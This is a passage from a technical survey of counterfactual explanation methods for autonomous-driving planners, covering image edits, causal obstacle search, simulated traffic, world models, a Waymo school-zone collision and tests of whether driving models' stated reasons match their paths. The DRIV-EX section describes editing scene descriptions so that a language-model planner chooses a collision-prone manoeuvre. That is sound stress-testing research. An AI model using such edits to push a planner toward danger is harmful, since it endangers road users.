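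ACE then marks the areas that changed noticeably and restores the original photograph everywhere else. This largely solves the reconstruction problem, because an unrelated brake light stays as the camera recorded it. On the same driving classifier that STEEX had explained, ACE flipped 99.9% of decisions. Its FID was 1.0 to 1.6, compared with 58.8 for STEEX. Jeanneret and colleagues warn that FID favors any method that leaves most pixels untouched, so they introduced a stricter version that compares the edited images with a separate set of photographs. ACE scored 6.3 to 6.5 on that version. They also found that the L1 distance produced more local edits and the squared-type distance broader ones, as in the two-variable example.

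Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same method. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reran ACE on BDD-OIA, a collection of labelled driving scenes. They obtained an FID of 9.5, compared with the 2.1 to 3.3 reported by Jeanneret and colleagues. On the stricter version of FID, they obtained 91.7, compared with about 22 in the earlier study. In both studies, at least 99.9% of decisions flipped.

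Qiao and colleagues' own method, CECAS, is risky for investigating failures. It is designed to separate the features that determine the correct label from those that tend to accompany it, and it penalises changes to the accompanying ones. The researchers argue that changing the shape of a traffic sign is less informative than changing what is on it, which is sensible if the aim is to learn what should matter. But if a car stopped because of a sign's shape, the shape is the explanation, and the penalty would steer the search away from it. The penalty could also hide the red and green gleams on buildings.

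In their tests on a smile classifier, the share of flipped decisions fell steadily as they increased the penalty, and they conclude that many of the flips at low penalties came from false cues. An investigator could run the search with and without the penalty. If the decision flips only without it, a false cue becomes a leading possible cause.

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) runs more than 30 times as fast as DiME, the older diffusion method it builds on. At each step, it recalculates which pixels most affect the decision and allows changes only to those (the top 10% in driving scenes). On driving scenes, though, it still explains a classifier that chooses between going forward and slowing down.

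### From stop/go classifiers to planners

All the driving classifiers in these studies take a single image as input. To explain a planner's path, one could define the decision loss as the gap between the planned speed and the speed the self-driving car should have kept. The generator would be harder to adapt, because it would have to show the same altered car in every camera and move it consistently from frame to frame.

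Recent work on planners edits images without searching for the smallest change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner that uses one front camera. A vision-language model suggested edits that suited the scene, such as adding pedestrians only where there is a crosswalk, and an image editor made them. The researchers then reran the planner on the edited images, keeping the car's past motion and route unchanged. Some features inside the planner responded consistently to the state of traffic lights and the presence of stop signs.

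These edits test possible causes drawn from what the language model has learned about driving, so they might well include a red light but are unlikely to include a red gleam on an office building.

Gagvani and colleagues also measured how much the image affects their planner's internal features by combining 9,000 images with different routes and past motions. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in those features, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. Roughly two thirds came from the route and the car's own motion. A search limited to image edits could return a large, strange edit for such a planner because the smallest change that would flip the decision is to the car's speed.

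Prompted edits need the same inspection as object removals. For *SparseWAM*, a November 2026 study of driving models, two people checked every edited image because generative editing "can fail silently".

### Several answers of the same size

Even a perfect generator would not make the answer unique. If the score in the two-variable example were 1.5 + 2a + 2b, every way of splitting a total change of −0.75 between a and b would have the same L1 distance. The program would return one of them, and which one might depend only on its starting point. Street scenes offer many such choices, since a red light, a closer car, a new pedestrian or worse visibility might each flip the decision from "go" to "stop".

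Searching one region at a time, as Jacob and colleagues did with the traffic light, lets investigators compare results across regions. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the program may have stalled or the generator may be unable to produce the change that would have flipped the decision.

### The search in the overpass case

In the invented overpass case, the four removal runs showed that the planner holds its speed only when both the shadow and the lorry are gone. A search can test whether a smaller change would be enough, but the choice of generator could easily make the result misleading. STEEX describes the whole road with one style code, so a band of shadow across the road might vanish when the generator rebuilds the image. The lorry alone is sufficient to make the planner brake, with a score of about 0.86, so the rebuilt image would still pass a check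 that looked only at the decision. A search starting from that image would need to change only the lorry, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the shadow was irrelevant.

The analyst therefore checks the rebuilt image for the shadow, and switches to a method that leaves the photograph unchanged outside the edited areas. The search now returns an image without the lorry and with the shadow about half as dark, which scores 0.49. A second run from a different starting point returns an image that also scores 0.49, in which the shadow is gone and the lorry's white side is now the same grey as the road.

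Both edits are valid counterfactual explanations, and each shows something the removals could not. With the lorry gone, lightening the shadow is enough to flip the decision, so the shadow's darkness matters and not just its presence. With the shadow gone, repainting the lorry is enough, which suggests that the planner was reacting more to a large bright surface than to a vehicle. The analyst can test both ideas by making the same changes to every frame of the original recording in an ordinary image editor and rerunning the planner.

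## Re-running the event with different positions, speeds and timings

Engineers rebuild the event in a simulator to find out whether the car would still have braked if it had arrived half a second later, or what would have happened if it had driven on. They change quantities such as the position of a lorry, the speed of the car behind or the moment a pedestrian steps out. Edited images don't show this, because they test only how the planner responds to a different picture of the same moment. Each simulated counterfactual is a change in metres or seconds, which an analyst can read directly, whereas an edited image may leave it unclear whether a car's distance or its size in the picture flipped the decision.

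### Why the simulation has to be closed-loop

A recording contains only what the sensors picked up along the path the car took. Suppose an edit in the overpass case makes the planner hold the car's speed instead of braking. After 1.5 seconds, the car would be 4.5 metres ahead of the recorded car, but the recorded frame still shows the road from the recorded car's position. This mismatch grows as the replay continues.

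A closed-loop simulator moves the car according to each command and computes the next sensor input from the new position. This matters most for failures that build up over several seconds. For example, a car may pass one obstacle slightly too far to the left and then have no room to avoid the second obstacle after it. An analyst who looks only at the last frame before the crash would miss where the failure began.

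Simulation loses some realism. A planner that braked for a real shadow may not brake for a simulated one, so the analyst has to reproduce the failure in the simulator before changing anything. The analyst also has to set rules for how other road users react, because a simulated driver who never brakes will run into any car that slows down in front, whatever caused the braking.

### What counts as a cause

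An analyst who can vary many things needs a rule for deciding which of them caused the failure. Under the simplest rule, the but-for test, A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. The philosopher David Lewis set out this test in 1973. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which the test fails because it identifies no cause. In one, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so if she had not thrown. In the other, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and either match is enough to start the fire.

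Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that deals with such cases. In the version Halpern later preferred, a fact, or a combination of facts, is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The fact was true and the outcome occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if the fact had been different and certain other facts had kept the values they actually had. The analyst may choose which other facts to hold fixed, or hold none.
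3. No smaller part of the combination meets the second condition by itself.

In the first example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails the test because Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle without it. In the forest fire example, only removing both matches prevents the fire, so Halpern's later version treats the two matches together as the cause and each match as part of it. Earlier versions let the analyst set one match aside and then test the other, so Elimelech and colleagues count each arsonist's act as an actual cause.

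Both patterns occur in traffic. A car braking for one pedestrian just before a second one steps out is like the bottle example, and the overpass case is like the forest example.

### Which obstacles are enough to reproduce a crash

Elimelech and colleagues applied this framework to a simulated car whose neural network steers it along a track full of obstacles. Their method treats the car's software as a black box. Each obstacle is a variable that is either present or absent, and the outcome is whether the same crash happens again.

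A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the original crash when they are the only ones on the track, and that fails to do so if any of them is left out. One crash may therefore have several sufficient explanations of different sizes.

A moving car required some extra rules. The shape of the track stays fixed, because a crash on a different track would be a different accident. Obstacles that the car had not yet detected when it crashed cannot be part of the explanation. The car must also hit the same obstacle as before. In one example, the car still crashed after the researchers removed an obstacle, but it hit something else, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash.

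Trying every combination of obstacles guarantees the smallest explanation, but soon takes too many runs. The researchers therefore use a measure called responsibility to decide what to try first. An obstacle's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group that contains it and whose removal changes the outcome, with nothing in the group superfluous. If removing one obstacle changes the crash, its responsibility is 1. If two have to go together, each has a responsibility of 1/2. The faster method works like this:

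1. Remove random groups of obstacles and run the simulation again each time, for example 200 times.
2. Keep the groups whose removal changed the crash, and drop any that contain a smaller such group.
3. Estimate each obstacle's responsibility from the groups that are left.
4. Starting with an empty track, add obstacles in order of responsibility until the original crash recurs.
5. Try all the smaller combinations of the added obstacles and keep the smallest that still reproduces the crash.

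The test set was 32 crashes in LiteRacer, an open-source driving simulator, with eight crashes for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians.

| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Runs, every combination | Runs, guided by responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided method found an explanation of the smallest possible size in every case. It needs fewer runs than a full search only in crowded scenes, because when there are few obstacles, a full search takes fewer than the method's 200 preliminary runs. Leaving out the fifth step reduced the total to little more than 200 runs, but the explanations for scenes with 15 obstacles then contained a median of 7.5 obstacles instead of 3.

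The model has no variables for intermediate events, such as where the car was after passing the second obstacle. Halpern's solution to the bottle example needs such a variable (whether Billy's rock hit), so this method cannot use that solution. Elimelech and colleagues leave models with a proper order of events to later work.

### Which changes would have prevented it

Knowing how to reproduce a crash helps engineers who need more examples of a rare failure, but they may still not know how to prevent one. A second paper from the same group, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, October 2026), is about this distinction. It defines a necessary explanation as a smallest set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene changes the outcome.

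In one of their examples, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two alone could not have caused it. Removing obstacle 6 would also work, but only trivially, because it is the obstacle the car hits, so the researchers did not allow it in the tests.

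Under these definitions, the shadow and the lorry are each a sufficient explanation in the four removal runs of the overpass case. The only necessary explanation is the pair, so each object has a responsibility of 1/2. An engineer can reproduce the braking with either object but has to deal with both to prevent it.

Removing an object can change the outcome without making the scene safe. Under the formal definition, a removal counts even if the car avoids obstacle 6 and then hits obstacle 9. An investigator who wants to know how the car could have got through unharmed has to check separately that no other collision occurs.

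The search reverses the June method. It ranks obstacles by responsibility after 50 random trials, removes them from the full scene in that order until the outcome changes, and then looks for a smaller set among those removed. Yaacov and colleagues tested it on 12 tracks in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more detailed simulator, with 100 crashes per track and 15 to 19 obstacles in each. In all 75 pairings of track and obstacle number, it needed fewer runs than trying every combination, but the savings varied widely. The average fell from 264 runs to 60 on one long, wide LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, but only from 340 to 324 on the curved MetaDrive track with 19.

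The researchers then used necessary explanations to generate counterfactuals in which obstacles move instead of disappearing. They compared this method with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns to predict the car's behavior from past passes and failures, then uses the predictions to search for a safe scene close to the original. Each method had 400 simulation runs per crash. The new method used a third of its runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in them.

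On LiteRacer, the new method and random changes both found a valid counterfactual every time, so this result is only weak evidence in the new method's favor. DeCaF sometimes failed. On MetaDrive, which was harder, no method succeeded every time in all settings, but the new method had the highest success rate in each setting and found a valid counterfactual in most cases.

The counterfactuals also differed in how far they departed from the original scene. These are average distances for scenes with 19 obstacles:

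| Track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, winding, short and narrow | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| MetaDrive, straight | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| MetaDrive, mixed | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The new method made the smaller change in 74 of the 75 settings. The exception was a long, narrow LiteRacer track with 15 obstacles, where DeCaF averaged 0.39 and the new method 0.49. The averages cover only crashes for which all three methods succeeded, so they leave out the hardest crashes. DeCaF did about as well when the budget was small, but it was slower throughout. On one LiteRacer track, for example, it took 18 minutes and the new method took 11.

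The work above covers only fixed obstacles and a car that always behaves the same way in the same scene. Testing a planner whose output varies between runs would require many more simulations. Neither paper covers a car that brakes when there is no real hazard. An analyst could study that case by defining the outcome as "the car brakes" instead of "the car hits obstacle 6", but the simulated scene would have to contain whatever the planner wrongly treated as a hazard.

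### Varying what other drivers do

Other vehicles can turn, slow down or give way, as well as be present or absent. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a method that explains a planner's choice by simulating many ways the traffic could have behaved.

In CEMA's main example, a vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. A passenger asks why. CEMA rolls the situation back to before the lane change and simulates 100 alternative versions of what follows. In each one, it draws destinations and paths for the other vehicles from a probability model, runs the self-driving car's planner in response, and records whether the car changes lanes.

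To find the purpose of the manoeuvre, CEMA compares the planner's average rewards in worlds with and without it. If the car needs 12 seconds to reach its goal when it changes lanes and 14 when it doesn't, and the other rewards hardly differ, the explanation is that changing lanes saves time. To find the trigger, CEMA describes each world by yes-or-no features, such as "vehicle 1 decelerates", and fits a statistical model (logistic regression) that predicts the lane change from them. The features with the largest weights become the explanation, which in this case was that the other vehicle was slower than the car and decelerating.

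CEMA's answers agreed with experts' explanations in four scenarios. It still picked out the main causes with 20 vehicles in the first scenario, which produced 180 features, most of them irrelevant. The results changed little with fewer simulated worlds or less accurate predictions of other drivers' behaviour.

The ranking is based on correlations within the simulated worlds. If a vehicle always slows down when it turns right, the statistical model cannot separate the effects of slowing and turning on the planner's lane change, and may divide the weight between them. An analyst could separate these effects by simulating a vehicle that slows down but goes straight.

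CEMA also received the true positions and speeds of all vehicles in these tests, so it explained the planner's choice assuming that perception was correct. In the overpass case, CEMA in this form would vary what other vehicles do and could never identify the shadow as a cause.

In a study with 200 participants, people rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as the best ones written by other people. Those ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed, not how faithfully they described the car's decision-making.

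### Editing a written description of the scene

Some experimental planners are language models that take a text description of the scene as input. The description lists the car's own speed and the type, position and speed of each nearby vehicle, and the model outputs a lane decision and a path. A program can therefore change the scenario by editing the words and numbers in the description.

Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *DRIV-EX*, look for the smallest edit that changes such a planner's decision. The aim is the same as in the search for image counterfactuals, and so is the main difficulty. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. A program can easily adjust the embeddings until the decision flips, but converting them back into words often produces gibberish. DRIV-EX therefore uses the adjusted embeddings only as a guide.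 A second copy of the language model, without the driving training, rewrites the description one piece at a time, choosing at each position i the piece v that maximises

l(i, v) + B(i, v) + B′(i, v)

Here l measures how naturally the piece continues the text, B increases as the piece gets closer to the adjusted embedding, and B′ increases as it gets closer to the original word. After 15 rounds, the program returns the rewritten description most like the original among those that flip the decision.

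Cardiel and colleagues tested the program on LC-LLM, a planner for motorway driving, in scenes from real traffic where a collision was possible but the planner had chosen a safe manoeuvre. An attempt succeeded if the planner chose the dangerous manoeuvre instead, the text kept its required format and the description stayed very similar to the original.

| Language model inside the planner | DRIV-EX | Best of the other methods |
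|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 61.3% | 58.7% |
| Mistral | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.4% | 30.0% |

DRIV-EX has a clear lead only for Mistral. The Llama 3 percentages are consistent with a set of 75 scenes. If that was the number, DRIV-EX succeeded in two more scenes than its closest rival, GCG, though GCG used about five times as much computing.

Planting known faults in a planner is a better way to test whether the explanations are right. The researchers trained one planner to rely on whether its own vehicle was a car or a truck, and another to rely on the last digit of other vehicles' speeds. For the first planner, DRIV-EX changed the vehicle type in 89.5% of successful counterfactuals, compared with 8.0% for words that had no planted role. For the second, it changed the last digits in 52.9% of cases and other positions in 5.3%. DRIV-EX therefore tends to find the feature the planner relies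 on, but a single counterfactual would miss the subtler fault about half the time.

The researchers also looked for faults they had not planted. In more than half of the 33 cases where DRIV-EX turned "keep lane" into a right lane change that ended in a collision, it altered the car's sideways speed. They conclude that the planner treats movement to the right as a reason to change lanes, even when that is unsafe. This seems plausible, but in recorded traffic a car that is already moving sideways usually is changing lanes, so the planner may have learned an accurate pattern and too little about safety. Retraining it without sideways speed and acceleration reduced collisions only from 753 to 736. The drop should have been larger if relying on sideways movement had caused most of the collisions.

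Text similarity is also a poor measure of how much two driving situations differ. One counterfactual changed the car's own speed and lowered another vehicle's speed from 98.21 to 93.21 km/h. Changing 98.21 to 18.21 would alter only one digit too, but it would slow that vehicle by 80 km/h instead of 5. The method also can't add or remove a vehicle, because the edited text must be the same length as the original.

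### Whether learned world models can supply the alternatives

Building a simulated copy of a real event takes work, and the copy never looks exactly like the road. A driving world model is a network that generates video of what a car's camera would record if the car moved in a given way. It could in principle turn an ordinary recording into a counterfactual simulator, and developers of several such models say theirs already can.

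Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, argue that the usual procedure answers a different question from the one an investigator asks. Suppose a red car came out of a side street, and the investigator asks what the camera would have recorded if the self-driving car had accelerated. The usual procedure gives the world model the video from before the red car appeared, together with the new path. Nothing in that input shows that a red car was coming, so the model generates a plausible future in which the street stays empty.

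The model predicts p(Y | H, a′), where Y is the future video, H is the video up to the moment of change and a′ is the alternative action. The investigator wants p(Y | H, F⁺) with the action changed to a′, where F⁺ is what the camera recorded after that moment. Pearl's method for this has three steps. The first, abduction, uses all the recorded evidence, including F⁺, to infer what the world was like. The second replaces the action with a′, and the third predicts what would have followed in that same world.

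Nobody can film the same real event twice with different driving, so Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator. They ran 186 cases three times each: once as the "recorded" event, once with the self-driving car moving differently (the correct answer) and once with the different movement but without the event. Each generated video covered one second. They scored it as

(Δ(video) − Δ(no event)) / (Δ(correct) − Δ(no event))

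where Δ is a video's similarity to the correct answer minus its similarity to the version without the event. A score of 1 means that the video matches the correct answer, and 0 that it matches the version without the event. If Δ is 0.10 for the correct answer, −0.10 for the version without the event and −0.02 for the generated video, the score is 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4.

Two published world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored 0.38 and 0.31. They scored 0.29 and 0.25 for vehicles emerging from a side street, where the earlier video gives the least warning. Both models were trained on different kinds of images from CARLA's, which may have lowered the scores somewhat, but the missing vehicles are what we would expect from the argument.

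The researchers then gave the models the missing evidence. Their program estimates the distance of every recorded pixel, works out where it would appear from the car's new position, and uses the world model to fill in only what the camera did not record. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Nearly all of that gain came from moving the recorded pixels, which alone produced scores of 0.68 and 0.67. Filling the gaps mainly made the pictures cleaner.

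In a control, the program used pixels from a different case with a similar event. The scores were still 0.62 and 0.64, although the pictures were much less like the correct answer on a separate measure of visual difference. An investigator needs the particular vehicle at the right time, and this score barely distinguishes it from a similar one.

For now, a world model can help fill in a short counterfactual video if it also receives the recording of what happened, but it does not replace a simulation of several seconds. The other vehicles in this test followed fixed scripts, which is reasonable for about a second. Over a longer period, they would react to the self-driving car's new action, but pixels copied from the recording would still show their original behaviour.

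### The Santa Monica collision

Companies also use simulated alternatives to judge their cars after a crash. On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car without passengers struck a nine-year-old girl in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped someone off in front of the school, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) adds that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

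Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

This counterfactual changes the driver. If the model is right, the girl was better off with Waymo's software driving than with an attentive person. The comparison does not identify what in the scene made the software brake when it did, or why the car was doing 17 mph past double-parked cars near a school. It puts the human driver in the same situation, so it seems to take the approach speed as given.

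A rough calculation shows how much the result can depend on what is held fixed. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second, so braking that much later could account for the whole difference between the two impact speeds. If the car had instead approached at √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph and braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped just short of the child, assuming she was in the same position.

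Approach speed is closer to what the regulator wants to know. NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It planned to look at how the software is meant to behave in school zones, including whether it keeps to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. To explain why the car was travelling at 17 mph, Waymo could re-run the approach without the parked vehicles, or with the crossing guard in a more visible place, and check whether the planned speed changes, but no such test is public.

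The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating and released preliminary findings on 3 March. The Straits Times mentioned NHTSA's investigation again on 9 November without reporting a result, and neither agency seems to have published a conclusion by early December.

### The car behind in the overpass case

Scenario variables also determine how much harm unnecessary braking does. In the overpass case, suppose that another car follows at the same 20 m/s, and its driver reacts 1.2 seconds late and then brakes in the same way, from 20 to 14 m/s. The gap shrinks by the drop in speed times the delay, which is 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 metres. A gap of 20 metres shrinks to 12.8, and there is no collision. If the gap is only 7 metres, the follower hits the car after about 2.4 seconds at a relative speed of 1.3 m/s, or just under 3 mph.

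The planner behaves identically in both versions. An investigator who starts from the collision would find several small changes that prevent it:

- a gap of 7.3 metres instead of 7
- a reaction time of 1.15 seconds instead of 1.2
- braking by the follower at 4.2 m/s² instead of 4

As with image edits, the units determine which of these changes counts as the smallest. All of them leave the brake score at 0.90, so they explain the collision but not the braking that led to it.

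## Testing the reasons the system gives for itself

Some driving systems output a reason as they act, and an investigator will probably read it before running any tests. A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model generates its reason as text. Other planners display scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", that engineers have built into the component that chooses the path. A reason can describe the road incorrectly even if it influenced the path.

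### Editing the text and computing the path again

A VLA of this kind first writes its reasoning, then computes the path from that text, the images and its other inputs. Researchers can therefore stop the model between the two steps, replace the text and let it continue.

Manalu and colleagues, whose object removals showed that text and path can disagree, also did this with AutoVLA, ORION and the two Alpamayo models. They kept the images, motion history and random seed fixed, so any change in the path had to come from the text. They used five edits:

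- Deletion: leave the reasoning empty.
- Filler: put in meaningless characters of the same length.
- Swap: insert the decision sentence from another scene.
- Rewrite: have a language model change the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
- Negation: insert a fixed sentence that denies the decision, for example that there is no need to stop.

Deletion and filler test whether the model needs any reasoning text, while the other edits change what the text means.

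A network may react to new wording even when the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own text and subtracted the effect:

Δ = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance (ADE) between the path planned with the altered text and the path planned with the model's own text. If reversing the decision in the text moves the path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing the text moves it by 0.3, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 metres.

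They judged whether such a distance was large by comparing it with how far the same model's path moved when they blanked its cameras. For each edit, the table gives the effect minus the paraphrase effect, as a percentage of the blanking effect. The scenes came from DriveLM (799) and PhysicalAI-AV (349).

| Model and data | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
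| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

The strongest change of meaning, the rewrite for Alpamayo-1.5, moved the path by 0.64 metres, or 19.5% of the 3.28 metres that blanking moved it. For AutoVLA, removing the text had more effect than changing its meaning. Reversing ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase, perhaps because its planner receives an internal summary from the language model instead of the written words.

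Of the four models, only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. It has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1 but had additional training by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). That training may have made its path depend more on its text, but comparing two models is not enough to confirm this.

Camera blanking, though a convenient comparison, doesn't show how far the path should have moved if the model had followed the new text. A car that holds 10 m/s for four seconds travels 40 metres, while one that brakes at 4 m/s² stops after 12.5. Switching from "keep going" to "stop" should therefore move the end of the path by 27.5 metres. The rewrites moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average. That is very little for a stop but could be all that a nudge to one side requires, and the average combines both kinds of decision.

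If editing the text barely changes the path, the original text may still have been true. When an inserted sentence contradicts the images, relying on the images is often the safer choice. The text and the path may also come from the same internal features, so the text could describe the decision correctly without having influenced it. Testing whether the description is correct requires comparing the unedited text with the unedited path.

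### Whether the car goes the way the text says

Manalu and colleagues made this comparison for left and right. They took the scenes in which a model's text clearly indicated one side and checked whether its planned path ended to the left or right of the car's starting direction.

| Model and data | Path ended on the stated side | Median distance between "left" and "right" end points |
|---|---|---|
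| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Both Alpamayo models did about as well as a coin toss. This reverses the order of the editing experiment, in which Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of its text and AutoVLA responded little. A likely explanation for AutoVLA's result is that the route instruction shapes both its text and its path. If told to turn left, the model can write "left" and plan a left turn without the word influencing the path.

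The result for Alpamayo may look worse than it is. Its texts often describe small moves, such as nudging right to clear a barricade. On a road that bends left, a car can nudge right within its lane and still end up well to the left of where it was heading. If the roads in these scenes curve by several metres, that variation could hide a half-metre nudge even in the medians. Measuring the path against the centre of the lane would be a fairer test. Until someone does that, an investigator should not treat "nudge left" in an Alpamayo log as evidence of the car's planned path.

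The editing test takes little compute for a single event. The analyst reruns the recording with the model's own text, a paraphrase, an empty text and a reversed decision, using several random seeds for each. If the car brakes in every run, the images or other inputs caused the braking, not the wording.

### Asking models what matters in a scene

A reason is also more credible if the model can generally tell causes from bystanders. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, built a test of this from 850 recorded street scenes. They sorted the visible objects in each scene by their effect on the recorded car:

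- An active object is one whose absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading.
- A dormant object has no effect yet but could acquire one within half a second, such as a pedestrian at the kerb who might step out.
- A distractor is visible but has no plausible influence, such as a car parked well to the side.

A language model drafted these classifications, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the drafts. From the corrected versions, the researchers produced 7,285 questions, most of them yes-or-no. Some are about what would happen if an object changed, and others are about whether the car would still have acted as it did if something had been different. The researchers also produced 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes.

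The test covered ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models. The best answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four of the thirteen scored below chance, which was about 46% for this mix of question types. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points below the general models they were built on, so training a model to drive seems to have reduced its ability to answer such questions.

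Models that answered more questions correctly did not tend to produce more accurate paths. But with only ten to thirteen models, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.55 to be distinguishable from noise, so a moderate one could have been missed. When a question described an altered scene, most models changed their path either too much or hardly at all. The reference paths for these scenes are synthetic, though, because nobody drove in them.

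A model can score low on these questions and still explain itself faithfully, because the correct answers describe what influenced the recorded car, not the model. If a model mistakenly brakes for a parked car and gives that car as its reason, the explanation is faithful, but the benchmark would mark it wrong. A high score doesn't establish faithfulness either, because a model can correctly identify what matters in a scene and plan its path from something else.

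Writing about causes can change a model's decision without making it better grounded. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five vision-language models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. They trained each model twice, once to write a counterfactual about what would have prevented the accident before deciding, and once without this step. With the counterfactual, every model did better in scenes where stopping was right and worse where keeping speed was right. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, correct stops rose from 21.7% to 45.7%, while correct decisions to keep speed fell from 59.3% to 45.1%.

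The models had become more cautious in general. Their visual attention hardly changed, and hiding an irrelevant object altered their decisions about as often as hiding the object that caused the accident. If the same happens in a car, a system that writes about what could go wrong might brake unnecessarily more often, and its log would contain a plausible reason each time.

### Making the stated facts binding

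Engineers can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving the text a fixed role in the decision. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) left the existing planner Drive-JEPA unchanged and added a separate vision-language model that fills in a fact sheet about the scene. The sheet includes the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the positions of road users and the free distance before the first required stop.

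A program then checks the planner's 32 candidate paths against the sheet. It rejects a path that

- leaves the stated free width by more than 0.5 metres,
- passes within 0.5 metres of a stated road user,
- uses an oncoming lane,
- crosses the stop line at a red light, or
- runs more than 3 metres past the stated free distance.

The car takes the planner's highest-ranked remaining path, or its original choice if none remain. Whenever the check changes the path, the log can record the rule and the fact responsible, because the planner would otherwise have kept its original choice.

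The researchers tested this on navhard, a set of difficult real scenes and simulated follow-ups, scored from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. The unchanged planner scored 41.2, and the version with the fact check scored 43.6. Swapping paths could have produced this 2.4-point gain regardless of what the facts said, so the researchers ran two controls. In the first, the fact check used facts from other scenes, and the planner scored 3.5 points lower than it did with facts from the right scene. The second, stricter control switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames as the fact check did, but without consulting any facts. The planner scored 2.0 points higher with the fact check than with this control (95% interval −0.1 to 4.2), so the content of the facts may or may not have helped.

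With exact facts from maps and annotations, the margin over the corresponding control was 3.6 points (interval 1.7 to 5.6). This suggests that accurate facts help and that the model's errors removed part of the benefit. On real images, the model missed about a third of red lights and described the road as clear in a fifth of the scenes that required a stop.

Jain and colleagues also gave the facts to two learned components without prescribing how to use them. One re-ranked the candidate paths. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of frames, so the facts did affect it, but it scored 35.5 with them and 36.7 without. Its chosen path agreed with the fact sheet only about half the time. Both components were weak, scoring below the original planner, so a better design might make more use of the same facts.

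The fact check changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated fact in 40% of them. An investigator using such a system would know why the path changed, but would often find that the reason was false. Stopping for a red light that isn't there would still be phantom braking, but it would be easy to trace, because the log would include the red light and the recording would show that there was none. The check explains only its own interventions, because the fact sheet plays no part when the planner brakes by itself.

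### Concepts built into the planner

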